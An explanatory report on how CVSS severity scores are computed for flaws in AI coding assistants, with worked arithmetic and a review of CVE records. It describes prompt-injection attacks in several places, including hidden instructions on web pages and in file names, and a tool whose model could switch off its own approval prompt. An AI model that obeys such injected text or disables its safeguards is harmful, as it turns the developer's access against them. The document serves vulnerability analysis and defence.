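# CVSS severity scores for vulnerabilities in AI coding assistants

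## How CVSS turns a description of a flaw into a number

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a public standard for rating the severity of flaws in software, hardware and firmware on a scale from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US-based non-profit organisation that supports computer security incident response teams, owns the standard and lets anyone use it for free. The first version came out in 2004, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide*. Two versions are in use today, 3.1 and 4.0. FIRST released version 4.0 on 1 November 2023. To score a flaw, a person answers a fixed list of questions, which FIRST calls metrics. The answers in short form are called a vector string. Version 3.1 uses a formula to turn the answers into a number, while version 4.0 uses a lookup table with small corrections. Vendors normally publish the base score, which depends only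 on properties of the flaw that FIRST treats as constant over time and across users.

Vendors now apply CVSS to AI coding assistants. A coding assistant is software in which a language model reads a developer's project and can edit files, run commands or call other services. The developer types a request, such as asking why a test fails. The model replies with text that names an action, and ordinary program code carries out the action and returns the result to the model as more text. This repeats until the task is done. Commands typically run under the developer's own account, so the assistant can reach whatever the developer can, including source code, saved access keys, the company's code repositories and sometimes its servers. Many assistants show the user an approval prompt before they take a sensitive action.

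Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. It works because the model receives the developer's request, files and web pages as one stream, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which words carry the user's authority. The attacker needs no account on the developer's machine and only has to write something the assistant will later read, such as a web page or a bug report. Such an attack is model-mediated, meaning that it succeeds only if a language model acts on the attacker's text.

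A reported flaw like this usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, the public entry that gives one vulnerability its identifier, such as CVE-2025-53773. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue these records and usually attach their own scores. A CNA can be the vendor of the flawed product. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), republishes the records and adds its own scores to some of them, so one flaw can have two scores that disagree. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* lists only base scores and leaves adjustments for time and place to the reader. The NVD website also displays CVSS version 4.0 data.

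This report uses an invented flaw, called the example flaw, to show the arithmetic. In it, an assistant fetches a web page that contains hidden instructions and then runs commands as the developer. The flaw's CVSS version 3.1 base score is 8.8. Its vector string consists of eight pairs of abbreviations, starting with AV:N, which is short for an Attack Vector of Network.

### The eight base metrics of version 3.1

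Each pair in that string gives a metric and the value the scorer chose for it. The definitions below come from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*. Four metrics describe how hard the flaw is to exploit, three describe the damage, and one, Scope, describes whether the damage crosses a security boundary.

The scorer uses Attack Vector (AV) to state how remote the attacker can be. Network means the attack can come from one or more network hops away, including across the internet. Adjacent limits the attacker to the same local network, Bluetooth range or a similarly restricted zone. Local covers an attacker who works at the keyboard, logs in remotely or relies on another person to open a malicious document. Physical means the attacker has to touch the device. FIRST ranks more remote attacks as more severe because more people can attack across a network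 than can walk up to a machine.

Attack Complexity (AC) covers conditions outside the attacker's control. It is Low if the attacker can expect repeatable success. It is High if the attacker must first make some measurable effort, such as collecting details about the target, winning a race condition (acting within a brief window in the program's timing) or getting into the network path between two machines. FIRST does not specify how much effort is required. Actions that a user must take are scored under a different metric.

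Privileges Required (PR) is the access an attacker must have before the attack starts. None means no access, Low means an ordinary user's access, and High means significant control, such as an administrator's. In version 3.1, User Interaction (UI) is Required if someone other than the attacker must act before the attack can work, and None otherwise.

Scope (S) depends on what FIRST calls a security authority, a mechanism such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox that controls which users and processes may access which files and resources. Scope is Unchanged if exploiting the flaw affects only resources under the same authority as the flawed component, and Changed if it affects something under a different authority. A database that serves a single application counts as part of that application, even if the database has its own access controls.

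The last three metrics measure losses of Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I) and Availability (A), meaning whether the attacker can read data, alter data, or stop the service from working. Each is rated High, Low or None. A partial loss can still be High if its consequence is direct and serious, so the theft of one administrator password is enough for Confidentiality High. Availability refers to the service, not its data, so an attacker who deletes web pages from a server that keeps running has harmed only Integrity. Scorers count only what the attacker gains from the flaw. If an attacker could already read the files and the flaw lets them change those files too, Confidentiality is None and only Integrity counts.

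Every answer has a fixed weight:

| Metric | Answers and weights | Example flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 | Network |
| Attack Complexity | Low 0.77, High 0.44 | Low |
| Privileges Required | None 0.85, Low 0.62 (0.68 if Scope is Changed), High 0.27 (0.5 if Scope is Changed) | None |
| User Interaction | None 0.85, Required 0.62 | Required |
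| Scope | Unchanged or Changed; no weight, selects the equations | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (each) | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | High, High, High |

The answers for the example flaw are defensible, though scorers could dispute several of them. Attack Vector is Network because the page is on the open internet. Privileges Required is None because the attacker has no account on the developer's machine. User Interaction is Required because the developer has to give the assistant a task. Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability are all High because commands that run as the developer can read, change or destroy what the developer's account holds. The Low rating for Attack Complexity assumes that the model reliably obeys the hidden text.

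### The equations

Version 3.1 first combines the three losses into an impact sub-score, ISS:

$$\text{ISS} = 1 - (1 - C)(1 - I)(1 - A)$$

Scope then decides which impact equation applies:

$$\text{Impact (Unchanged)} = 6.42 \times \text{ISS}$$

$$\text{Impact (Changed)} = 7.52 \times (\text{ISS} - 0.029) - 3.25 \times (\text{ISS} - 0.02)^{15}$$

Exploitability is a plain product:

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

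If Impact is zero or less, the base score is 0. Otherwise:

$$\text{Base (Unchanged)} = \text{Roundup}\left(\min[\text{Impact} + \text{Exploitability},\ 10]\right)$$

$$\text{Base (Changed)} = \text{Roundup}\left(\min[1.08 \times (\text{Impact} + \text{Exploitability}),\ 10]\right)$$

Roundup rounds its input up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1 and 4.00 stays 4.0. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the same formulas, so anyone with the vector string can check a published score.

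Each additional High loss adds less to the impact figure. With Scope Unchanged, one High and two Nones give an impact of 3.60, two Highs and a None give 5.18, and three Highs give 5.87, so the third High adds only about 0.7. The exploitability weights are multiplied together, so changing Attack Complexity from Low to High reduces the exploitability figure by 43%, whatever the other answers are. Exploitability can never exceed 3.89, against 5.87 for impact, so damage counts for more than ease of attack.

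The two maxima add up to 9.76, so no flaw with Scope Unchanged can score above 9.8. With Scope Changed, the separate impact equation and the factor 1.08 raise the highest possible sum to about 10.7, so the formula caps scores at 10.

FIRST also offers optional labels, which most readers remember better than the numbers. A score of 0.0 is "none", 0.1 to 3.9 is "low", 4.0 to 6.9 is "medium", 7.0 to 8.9 is "high", and 9.0 to 10.0 is "critical".

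### The example flaw, worked through

The three Highs leave (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.0852 of the original protection, so ISS is 0.9148. Multiplying by 6.42 gives the impact:

$$6.42 \times 0.9148 = 5.87$$

The four exploitability answers give:

$$8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.62 = 2.84$$

The sum is 8.71, and Roundup turns it into 8.8. Ordinary rounding would have produced 8.7.

Computers store decimal fractions imprecisely, which can cause errors in Roundup. On many systems, JavaScript computes 0.1 + 0.2 as very slightly more than 0.3, which a naive Roundup would raise to 0.4. FIRST therefore suggests multiplying the input by 100,000, converting it to a whole number, and doing the rest in integer arithmetic. For the example flaw, the whole number is 870,837. Because this is not a multiple of 10,000, the procedure takes the 87 complete ten-thousands, adds one, and divides by ten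 to get 8.8.

The calculation largely explains why flaws in coding assistants so often score "high". A flaw that lets an attacker run commands as the developer usually gets three High impact ratings, which together add 5.87 points. It then needs only about 1.03 of the 3.89 possible exploitability points to be rated "high", and a little over 3.02 to be rated "critical". The example flaw has 2.84, less than 0.2 short of "critical", and it loses exploitability points only because the attack requires user interaction.

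Different flaws can get the same score. If the attack needed no user but required an ordinary account on the system, Privileges Required would drop from 0.85 to 0.62, User Interaction would rise from 0.62 to 0.85, and the product would be the same. An attack that needs neither a user nor an account but must come from the local network also scores 8.8, because the Attack Vector value Adjacent has a weight of 0.62 too. Version 3.1 allows 2,592 combinations of base answers but at most 101 possible scores. This is a practical reason for FIRST's requirement that anyone who publishes a score also publish its vector string.

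Constants such as 6.42 and 0.62 come from fitting the formula to the judgments of the CVSS Special Interest Group, the committee of volunteers that maintains the standard. The committee assigned metric values to real vulnerabilities and sorted them into low, medium, high and critical. It then worked with the firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the parameters until the formula roughly reproduced those groups, accepting a deviation of 0.5. According to FIRST, a combination of metric values that the committee expected to rate as "high" may score anywhere between 6.6 and 9.3. A score of 8.8 could also belong to a combination that the committee had rated critical.

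NIST (2022) examined the accuracy of the base score equations and noted that no ground truth existed to check them against. It found that the equations represent the expert opinion of CVSS's maintainers. That is some reassurance about the formula, but it doesn't show that the scores match the damage flaws actually do. The decimal place in a score such as 8.8 makes it reproducible without making it a measurement of that damage.

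### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) leaves Attack Vector and Privileges Required mostly unchanged but reworks most of the other base metrics, increasing the total from eight to eleven.

Version 4.0 splits Attack Complexity in two. Version 3.1 rated complexity High both when an attacker had to defeat a deliberate defence and when they only had to repeat an attempt until the timing was right, although defeating a defence takes far more skill. Attack Complexity now covers only security measures that the attacker must get around, such as the random arrangement of a program's memory. A new metric, Attack Requirements (AT), covers conditions that arise from how the system is deployed and run and that nobody put there for protection. Its value is None or Present, and Present applies when the attacker must win a race condition or sit on the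 network path between two machines. FIRST adds that such an attack may have to be launched several times against one target before it succeeds. This matters for language models, which do not always respond to the same text in the same way.

User Interaction now has three possible values: None, which is unchanged, Passive and Active. Passive means the user does something limited and involuntary, such as visiting a website where the attacker has planted malicious content, without overriding any protection. Active means the user takes specific, conscious steps with the attacker's material or undermines a protection. FIRST's examples include accepting or dismissing a security warning. For a coding assistant, the value will depend largely on whether the user saw an approval prompt before the assistant followed the hidden instructions and ran the command.

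CVSS version 4.0 replaces the Scope metric with two sets of impact metrics, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023). The scorer rates confidentiality, integrity and availability once for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw (VC, VI, VA), and again for any subsequent system, meaning any other system harmed through it (SC, SI, SA). In version 3.1, a scorer who found damage to both kinds of system had to report only the worse outcome.

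CVSS defines a system broadly, as all the computing logic that, from the customer's point of view, works together with a coherent function and a set of security policies. For example, FIRST counts a smart speaker and a database that serves only that speaker as one vulnerable system. The boundaries are harder to define for a coding assistant, because it works inside an editor or terminal on a developer's machine and has keys to services elsewhere.

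Suppose the scorer treats the developer's interaction in the example flaw as passive and sees no harm outside the vulnerable system. The version 4.0 string then has Network for Attack Vector, Low for Attack Complexity, None for both Attack Requirements and Privileges Required, and Passive for User Interaction. All three losses are High for the vulnerable system and None for subsequent systems.

### Where the version 4.0 numbers come from

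For version 4.0, the committee derived the scores from expert judgements about which flaws are worse than others, instead of using an equation like the one above.

The base metrics, together with the optional ones for threats and for a customer's own environment, allow about 15 million possible vectors, far too many for volunteers to rank. So the committee sorted the metrics into groups and gave each group a few levels. For example, Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction form one group with three levels. A flaw is at the top level if attackers can exploit it over the network, without privileges and without any action by a user. It is at the middle level if only one or two of those conditions hold and the attack isn't physical, and at the bottom level otherwise.

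CVSS 4.0 groups its metrics and assigns each group a level. Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction together have three levels, and Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements together have two. Harm to the vulnerable system, combined with how much the customer depends on that system, has five. Harm to subsequent systems has three, and so does the state of known exploits. Multiplying 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 gives 270 sets of vectors, which FIRST calls MacroVectors. FIRST treats the vectors in each set as roughly equally severe.

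Experts then compared vectors representing the different sets and judged which was more severe. The committee turned these judgements into a ranking using the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rate players. Each comparison counts as a match, in which the set judged more severe gains points and the other loses them. The gap in points between two sets predicts how often an expert would call the higher-rated one more severe. With the usual chess settings, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. Someone must choose the method's settings, but FIRST reports that the choices tended to converge on similar values, and it regards the resulting order as stable.

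The ranked list did not show where one severity label should end and the next begin, so the committee asked its more than 30 members to mark the three boundaries between low, medium, high and critical. Five did, and the committee averaged their choices without changing the order. The labels that most readers will see therefore rest on the judgement of five people, although the order comes from a systematic round of comparisons. The difference between 8.9 (high) and 9.0 (critical) should probably not be given much weight.

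The committee then had to fit many sets into the few scores available in each band. The "critical" band, for example, has only eleven, from 9.0 to 10.0. A clustering algorithm gave the same score to sets whose Elo points were closest. The last step was a small correction within each set so that, where possible, changing a single answer would change the score.

The most severe vector in a set receives the set's full score from the lookup table. For any other vector, the calculator counts, group by group, how many single steps separate it from the most severe one, and divides by the largest number of steps possible in that set. It multiplies this fraction by the gap between the set's score and the score of the next set down. It then averages the results over the groups, leaving out any group that has no lower set. Finally, it subtracts the average from the set's score and rounds to one decimal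 place.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives 9.3 for a flaw that anyone on the network can exploit without user interaction and that does full damage to the vulnerable system, or 8.7 if a firewall restricts the attacker to an adjacent network. FIRST's version 4.0 specification puts that adjacent attack in the same set as a network attack with passive user interaction, and ranks both among the set's most severe members. The example flaw with passive interaction therefore needs no correction and also scores 8.7.

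The two very different procedures therefore produce scores within 0.1 of each other. Neither distinguishes among the three top members of that set, the third of which is a network attack that needs low privileges and no user interaction. Version 3.1 scored all three 8.8. The closeness of the scores is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because the committee placed the band boundaries with the aim of keeping version 4.0 compatible with version 3.

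### Reasonable worst case, and severity rather than risk

Two rules of interpretation apply to both versions, and a good many arguments about coding assistants turn on them.

A base score assumes the reasonable worst case, which FIRST describes as a plausible, high-impact attack on the product as people typically deploy it. Scorers should assume that the attacker knows the target in detail, including its ordinary defences. If the attack works only under a certain configuration, they should assume that configuration as long as it is reasonable. FIRST considers a configuration unreasonable if someone has deliberately made the target vulnerable, for instance by switching off security features, or has gone against the vendor's documented advice. This rule matters for coding assistants because many of them let users turn off approval prompts.

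The rule also limits the scorer to the final outcome that they are confident the attacker can achieve. FIRST's version 3.1 guide compares two flaws that both reveal an administrator's password. In the first, a remote attacker gets the password from a web server, but there is no sign that the attacker can log in anywhere with it. The scorer counts only the loss of confidentiality, and the score is 7.5. In the second, the attacker is already a user of the machine and can log in again as administrator. All three losses are High, and the score is 7.8, even though the attacker needed access to the machine first. For the example flaw in the coding assistant, the outcome to score is control of an ordinary developer's account, including its files and permissions. A scorer should not assume that the developer has access to all of a company's systems, or that the assistant was running on an empty test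 machine.

The base score measures severity, not risk. Risk depends on whether anyone is attacking, how exposed the product is and what an organisation stands to lose, none of which the base score includes. FIRST stated this more strongly in version 3.1 after hearing concerns that people were using base scores in place of a full risk assessment, and repeated it in version 4.0. In both versions, customers can adjust the score with optional metrics for threats and local conditions.

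Some of the pressure to read the score as a measure of risk comes from outside FIRST. In 2007, the payment card industry adopted CVSS in its security standard and required merchants that process cards to show that none of their systems had a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. Under such a rule, the base score alone determines what someone must repair. Yet the example flaw has the same base score of 8.8 on a student's laptop as at a bank, regardless of how many attacks have exploited it.

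## Which flaws in coding assistants receive a score, and who decides

People use the phrase "AI vulnerability" for three things. The first is a language model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads. The second is the lack of a check between the model and a dangerous action, such as when a product runs any command the model writes without asking the user. The third is an ordinary software flaw in a program that includes a model. An attacker could exploit this kind of flaw even if the model were absent.

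The model's tendency to obey hidden instructions gives a CVSS scorer very little to rate on its own, because the model only writes text. If nothing acts on that text, all three losses are None and the version 3.1 formula returns 0. A scorer who treats a corrupted answer as a Low loss of integrity would get 4.3 for the example flaw. The other 4.5 points come from the assistant's ability to run commands as the developer with nothing to stop it.

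Scores in real records vary in much the same way. The records below come from *CWE-1427*, a page kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, and from GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a similar list in another vulnerability database. They all share the example flaw's first five answers, so their scores differ only because the losses differ.

| Product | What the attacker gains | C / I / A | Version 3.1 score |
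|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge for iOS | Spoofing | Low / Low / None | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-Reasonix, a coding agent | Instructions placed in the agent's prompt | Low / Low / Low | 6.3 |
| Strands Agents Tools, environment tool | Saved access keys | High / None / None | 6.5 |
| Lavish, an editor with an AI agent | Local files, and text queued for the agent | High / High / None | 8.1 |
| Strands Agents Tools (shell tool), Vibe-Trading, LangAlpha, MoviePilot | Commands or code run by the agent | High / High / High | 8.8 |

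The four products in the last row have the same vector string as the example flaw. Changing only Availability from High to None would lower the example flaw's score from 8.8 to 8.1, and changing Integrity to None as well would lower it to 6.5.

### What scorers usually mean by the flaw

Amazon's records for Strands Agents Tools, a set of ready-made tools for building AI agents, include an example of a missing check. The set's shell tool asked a person for consent before it ran a command, but the model could change a setting to turn that request off. An attacker whose text reached the model could use this to bypass the request. Amazon published the flaw on 3 August 2026, according to GCVE, and scored it 8.8.

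Three weeks later Amazon disclosed a similar flaw in the tool that runs Python code, which could receive the same kind of setting through another tool. In October it disclosed a third, in a tool that normally masks passwords and keys, because a crafted prompt could switch the masking off. In all three cases Amazon told users to install a new version of the toolkit, not to change the model. The model was assumed to follow the instructions it received, so the mistake was giving it control over a safeguard meant to restrain it.

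LangAlpha is an AI agent that can run shell commands and Python code. The security firm VulnCheck blames its flaw on the tools' lack of an allow-list (a list of permitted commands) and human approval.

The best-known research on coding assistants is IDEsaster, the security researcher Ari Marzouk's collection of flaws in AI-powered code editors and extensions. The Hacker News (2025) reported in December 2025 that he had found more than 30 flaws over six months, in products including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. He took the name from IDE (integrated development environment), a code editor with its surrounding tools. When the article was published, 24 of the flaws had CVE identifiers.

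The attacks in IDEsaster combine prompt injection with legitimate editor features. The injected text causes the model to use one of the assistant's tools, such as the one that edits files. An ordinary editor feature then responds to the tool's action by leaking data or running code. Marzouk told The Hacker News he was most surprised that "multiple universal attack chains affected each and every AI IDE tested". This finding covers only the products he chose to test, but it suggests a shared design problem rather than unrelated mistakes.

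Two records for Eclipse Theia, an open-source code editor with an AI chat agent, describe a similar chain in more detail. In one, GCVE lists a flaw in which the agent treated a project's file and folder names as part of its instructions. In the other, Theia automatically loaded prompt templates from the project, which could replace the agent's own instructions. An attacker had to get a developer to open a malicious project. The attack could then use two features unrelated to AI. Theia displays images in formatted text, and the request sent to a server to fetch an image can carry data out. Theia also lets a project define tasks, which run commands.

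None of these steps looks like a serious mistake on its own. Models are widely known to follow injected text, the file tool is supposed to edit files, and editors ran project tasks long before they included language models. Someone has to decide which step should have had a check, and the score depends heavily on that decision.

A flaw in Windsurf similar to the one in Theia received a much lower score. The security firm Tenable found that Windsurf added a file's name to the user's prompt and followed instructions contained in the name. Tenable scored only the injection itself, rated all losses Low, and gave it 4.6 under version 4.0. The Eclipse Foundation, which maintains Theia, also counted the data theft and commands that the injection led to, and gave its flaw 8.4. Tenable may have had no demonstration of anything worse. In that case, 4.6 would be consistent with FIRST's rule that scorers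 count only the outcome they are confident of, and a later finder who completed the chain could justify a much higher score for the same injection.

### The weakness category for prompt injection

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. CNAs can attach a CWE number to a CVE record to show the type of mistake. Since November 2024 the catalogue has had an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, with the official title "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". (LLM stands for large language model.)

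MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing a user's input from the developer's directives. MITRE files the entry under command injection, an old category for programs that let outside text become part of a command. Readers can infer almost nothing about severity from the category, because the consequences are what MITRE calls "entirely contextual". The same weakness might make a chatbot produce slurs, or let an attacker run code if the product passes the model's output to an interpreter.

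The category is also narrower than its nickname suggests. MITRE advises that a different category might fit if the root cause was misplaced trust in third-party sources, as may happen in indirect prompt injection, where the instructions arrive in material the assistant reads and not in what the user types. The example flaw is indirect in this sense, so a careful scorer could reasonably file it under another category.

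In mid-October 2026, GCVE counted 19 records that used CWE-1427. By mid-November, CIRCL counted 29. CNAs published all ten new records between 20 October and 11 November. The number is growing quickly but is still tiny compared with the tens of thousands of CVE records that appear each year.

The count also includes some mislabeled flaws. A calculator service for AI agents was labeled CWE-1427 for an ordinary flaw, in which the program passed unchecked mathematical expressions to a Python function that executes code. It scored 9.8, the highest in the category. Johnson Controls, which makes building equipment, used CWE-1427 for an installer that could load the wrong file. The correct label for that kind of mistake is CWE-427, so the extra digit was probably a typo.

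Searching for CWE-1427 gives far too low a count of the coding assistants that have had serious flaws. Of the eight products that The Hacker News named in its report on IDEsaster, only Windsurf has a record that GCVE lists under CWE-1427 for the years up to 2025. CVE-2025-53773, a well-known flaw in GitHub Copilot, is also missing from the category.

### The records for coding tools, sorted

CIRCL and GCVE together give details of 25 of the 29 records. The *CWE-1427* page on vuln.today, an aggregator whose summaries need checking against the original records, supplies scores for three more and the missing score for one Theia record. Of these 28 records, 15 concern coding assistants or software that works closely with them. The table gives base scores, and a dash means that only the other CVSS version's score is available.

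| Record | Product | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 | What the record mainly describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-75130 | Context7, which supplies documentation to coding agents | 9.0 | 6.4 | Missing check |
| CVE-2026-46580 | Eclipse Theia | – | 8.4 | Missing check |
| CVE-2026-44688 | Eclipse Theia | – | 8.4 | Missing check |
| CVE-2026-102344 | Lavish | 8.1 | – | Ordinary flaw |
| CVE-2026-96893 | GitLab, AI agent | 7.3 | – | Missing check |
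| CVE-2026-44246 | nnU-Net, agent that sorts bug reports | 7.2 | – | Missing check |
| CVE-2025-64320 | Salesforce Agentforce Vibes | 6.5 | – | Missing check |
| CVE-2025-10875 | Salesforce Anypoint Code Builder | 6.5 | – | Missing check |
| CVE-2024-3303 | GitLab, private issues | 6.4 | – | Missing check |
| CVE-2026-123653 | DeepSeek-Reasonix | 6.3 | 5.3 | Missing check |
| CVE-2025-64321 | Salesforce Agentforce Vibes | 5.3 | – | Missing check |
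| CVE-2025-64318 | Salesforce Anypoint Code Builder | 5.3 | – | Missing check |
| CVE-2025-36730 | Windsurf | – | 4.6 | Model's tendency |
| CVE-2026-15077 | GitLab, AI code review | 4.3 | – | Missing check |
| CVE-2026-123498 | Vikunja veans, which passes task lists to a coding agent | 3.7 | 2.1 | Missing check |

The last column involves judgement. The Salesforce descriptions are only one sentence each, so a stricter reader might leave them unsorted. Lavish counts as an ordinary flaw because its local server failed to check who was sending requests, which let a website read files from the developer's machine without involving a model. Even if some entries were sorted differently, a missing check would still be by far the most common.

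The other 13 records fit the same pattern less closely. Eight describe missing checks, and two, the calculator and the Johnson Controls installer, are ordinary flaws. Two concern chatbots that users could persuade to ignore their restrictions or reveal hidden instructions, so these records come closest to scoring the model's tendency. One, a customer chatbot called Millie, received 8.7 under version 4.0 because the scorer rated the loss of confidentiality High. The description of the Edge flaw is too short to classify.

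### Who issues the record, and who declines to

The CNA that issues a record normally decides both whether the report describes a vulnerability and how severe it is. CIRCL and GCVE name the CNA for 25 of the 28 records. The maker of the product issued 14 of those 25, including all the records for products from Amazon, GitLab, Salesforce and the Eclipse Foundation. GitHub issued two, for projects that it hosts. Outside organisations issued the other nine. VulnCheck issued six, and Tenable, Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE and the vulnerability database VulDB issued one each.

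A vendor that acts as its own CNA judges complaints about its own product, and it has wide discretion to decide that a coding assistant worked as intended. People install the software so that it will run commands. The documentation may warn against opening untrusted projects, and the user may have turned off the approval prompts or marked a folder as safe. If the user ignored the documented advice, the vendor can also cite FIRST's rule on unreasonable configurations.

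Finders reply, fairly, that developers open other people's code all day, and that an assistant that can safely read only trusted text is of limited use to them. A warning in the manual also does little for someone who never sees the injected instruction, which may be in a file name or on a web page that the assistant fetched by itself. The two sides disagree about who is responsible for keeping untrusted text away from dangerous tools, and nothing in the CVSS metrics settles that.

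When a vendor declines to assign a CVE identifier, no CVE record appears, so nobody can count refusals from the public databases. IDEsaster reported at least six more flaws than received identifiers. Vendors may have refused identifiers for some of these, and others may still have been pending.

A finder can also get a record through another CNA, as the nine records from outside organisations show, but this may be slow. A researcher at the firm Noma Security found the Context7 flaw, which became public on 5 March 2026. VulnCheck published the CVE record on 18 August, more than five months later, with a link to the supplier's response on LinkedIn. Until then, anyone who relied on CVE records to learn about flaws would have had no entry for this one, which VulnCheck rated "critical" under version 3.1.

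Some records are published without a score. Salesforce did not score the four records for its coding tools in November 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which adds information to other organisations' records, scored them between 5.3 and 6.5. CISA had only the one-sentence descriptions in Salesforce's records to work from, so these scores probably deserve less confidence than most.

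### Fewer second opinions from the NVD

Until April 2026, a reader who doubted a vendor's score could often look for a second one in the NVD. NIST's policy was to score every submitted CVE, even if the CNA had already done so. On 15 April, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer routinely do this. It will also "enrich" records, by adding details such as severity scores and lists of affected products, only if they meet its priority criteria. The NVD will still list the other records, labelled "Lowest Priority".

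NIST blames the volume of CVE submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference on the day of the announcement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

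NIST also set aside most of its backlog, which had been growing since early 2024. It moved every unenriched record that the NVD had published before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", and may enrich some of them later as resources allow. The backlog contained no flaws from CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be under attack, because NIST has always handled those first.

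For AI tools, the CNA's score will therefore often be the only one. Of the 28 records above, 21 appeared after the change. Many of the products are small open-source projects, which seem unlikely to rank high on a list meant to favour flaws with widespread impact. NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some serious flaws, and anyone can email it to request enrichment or a separate score. Such requests help a security team concerned about a particular product, but they don't replace a routine check on vendors who score their own flaws. Researchers also lose a large supply of paired scores to compare.

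NIST's decision to stop routinely adding second scores applies only to records that the CNA has already scored. But a record without a CNA score may wait indefinitely for a first score if it doesn't meet the priority criteria. Unless CISA or someone else provides one, as happened with Salesforce, software that sorts flaws by severity may have no score to use.

### Whether the published scores are typical

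This filtering casts doubt on any claim that flaws in coding assistants are unusually severe. Researchers have more reason to report an attack that runs commands than one that makes an assistant give a silly answer. Vendors find a demonstrated takeover harder to dismiss as intended behaviour. If mostly serious flaws receive scores, published scores will be high even if the average flaw is mild.

The real numbers are unknown, but a hypothetical example shows that the effect can be large. Suppose coding assistants contained 100 flaws, 20 of which would score "high" or "critical", and that 90% of those 20 received records but only 10% of the other 80 did. The database would then contain 18 severe flaws and 8 milder ones. A reader would conclude that 69% of the flaws were severe, when the true figure was 20%.

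The 28 records give the argument only limited support. Two are rated "critical", 14 "high", 11 "medium" and one "low", based on the version 3.1 score where there is one and the version 4.0 score otherwise. Only six of the 15 records for coding tools reach "high". So minor flaws get records, at least in this category, and the filter can't be as strict as in the simplest form of the argument.

There are good reasons not to rely on that result. The category leaves out nearly all of the products named in the IDEsaster report, whose flaws are the most likely to involve a full chain from injected text to running code. Some of the lower scores also look questionable. VulnCheck's description of the Vikunja flaw includes an agent altering a developer's files or running commands, but VulnCheck rated the losses of confidentiality and integrity Low and the loss of availability None. With three High ratings,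 the score would be 7.1 instead of 3.7. CISA rated the technical impact of two of the Salesforce flaws "total" in a separate field of the record but chose Low or None for each of the losses in CVSS. Three High ratings would have raised both scores from 6.5 to 9.8. If those three scores changed, nine of the 15 coding tools would be at "high" or above.

Averages are just as sensitive to the choice of records. The 23 records with a version 3.1 score average 7.1. vuln.today reports an average of 6.7 for its 17 records and no critical flaws, so its set excludes the calculator, which scored 9.8. With so few records, one or two decisions about what to include can move the average across the boundary between "medium" and "high".

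A proper test would need the reports that never became records. A vendor could publish every prompt-injection report it received over a year, with the outcome of each, and let outsiders score the rejected and accepted ones by the same rules. If the rejected reports scored much lower, selection would explain part of the high published scores. If they scored about the same, vendors would be turning away serious flaws, which is arguably a worse problem. IDEsaster could serve as a smaller test because one researcher applied similar attacks to many products. Someone would have to score all of its flaws without knowing which had identifiers in December 2025, then compare the 24 that did with the rest.

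## What the attacker needs and what the assistant already holds

Selective reporting may inflate the published scores, but flaws in coding assistants would tend to score high even if every one of them had a published record. The main reason is that an attacker with no prior access can write a few sentences on a web page and, if the attack works, do whatever the developer's account can do. The flaw scores high on exploitability because the attacker needs no prior access, and high on impact because the developer's account has broad access.

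### Whose privileges count

Privileges Required measures only the access an attacker has before the attack. In version 3.1, FIRST defines None as needing no access to the vulnerable system's settings or files. Low means an ordinary user's access, or access to non-sensitive resources only. High means control over settings and files that affect the whole vulnerable component.

The assistant's own privileges don't affect the Privileges Required value, which is the same whether the assistant runs as an administrator or as an ordinary user. Any difference between the two shows up in the three impact metrics. The example flaw is therefore still rated None, however much the developer's account can do.

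FIRST's scoring guidance supports that answer. It says the value is usually None for flaws that depend on social engineering, citing cross-site request forgery as one example. In that attack, a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches the visitor's login automatically, so the other site carries out the request as if the visitor had made it.

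Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without its authority tricks it into using that authority for them. An attacker who does this to a coding assistant doesn't need to steal a password or break a permission check. When the assistant opens a file for the attacker, the operating system allows it because the developer's account has permission to read the file. The permission check doesn't show that the request came from the attacker's web page.

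Confused deputies are much older than language models. Another of FIRST's examples is a PDF reader with a flaw in how it processes files. A PDF reader needs very little authority to do its job, so its makers can confine it to a sandbox without inconveniencing many users. But a coding assistant that can't read the project or run the tests is of little use, so developers want it to have the same authority that makes the impact ratings high.

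FIRST counts only an increase in access, and its *User Guide* (2019) tells analysts to compare the attacker's privileges before and after the attack. Here the attacker goes from no privileges to those of a developer's account. A vendor might object that the attack gains nothing because the assistant could already run the same commands. That objection is better suited to a dispute over whether the product has a vulnerability at all, and it has little bearing on the score once the vendor has conceded that it does.

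### When the attacker needs an account

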